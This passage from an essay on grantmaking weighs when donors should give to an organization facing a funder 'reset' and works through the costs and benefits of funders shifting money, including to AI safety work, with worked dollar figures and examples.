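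A donor who wants to help in this way has to decide when to give. If the money goes into the organization's reserve now, the lead funder may reduce its next grant. Holding the money until a reset keeps it from other work, and on the assumptions above there is only a 34 percent chance that the organization will need it within five years. Donors could instead promise in writing to give if the lead funder leaves. This would not add to the organization's bank balance, but it would let managers plan and might encourage other donors to join.

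### The case for resets

Resets can do more good than harm by moving money to better uses. Suppose a funder moves $2.1 million a year from an old program to new work that does 50 percent more good per dollar. Each year, the new grants do as much good as $3.15 million would have done in the old program, a gain of $1.05 million. A 12-month tie-off grant only delays that gain by a year. If the reset also destroyed specialized knowledge worth $2.1 million, the gain would make up for the loss in two years.

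This calculation assumes the funder is right about the 50 percent. Foundations are comparing an old program whose disappointments they have experienced with a new one they know mainly from its plans. Gates ended its small-schools giving before the best evidence showed that the New York schools had worked. If the new AI safety work were only 5 percent better, it would take 20 years to make up the same $2.1 million loss, and many people in the field expect AI to transform society sooner than that.

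Frequent resets may also discourage people from attempting difficult research. A researcher who expects the funder to change direction in two years has good reason to choose a one-year project. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding already favor less ambitious problems, and praised researchers who had taken risks on ideas that did not work out.
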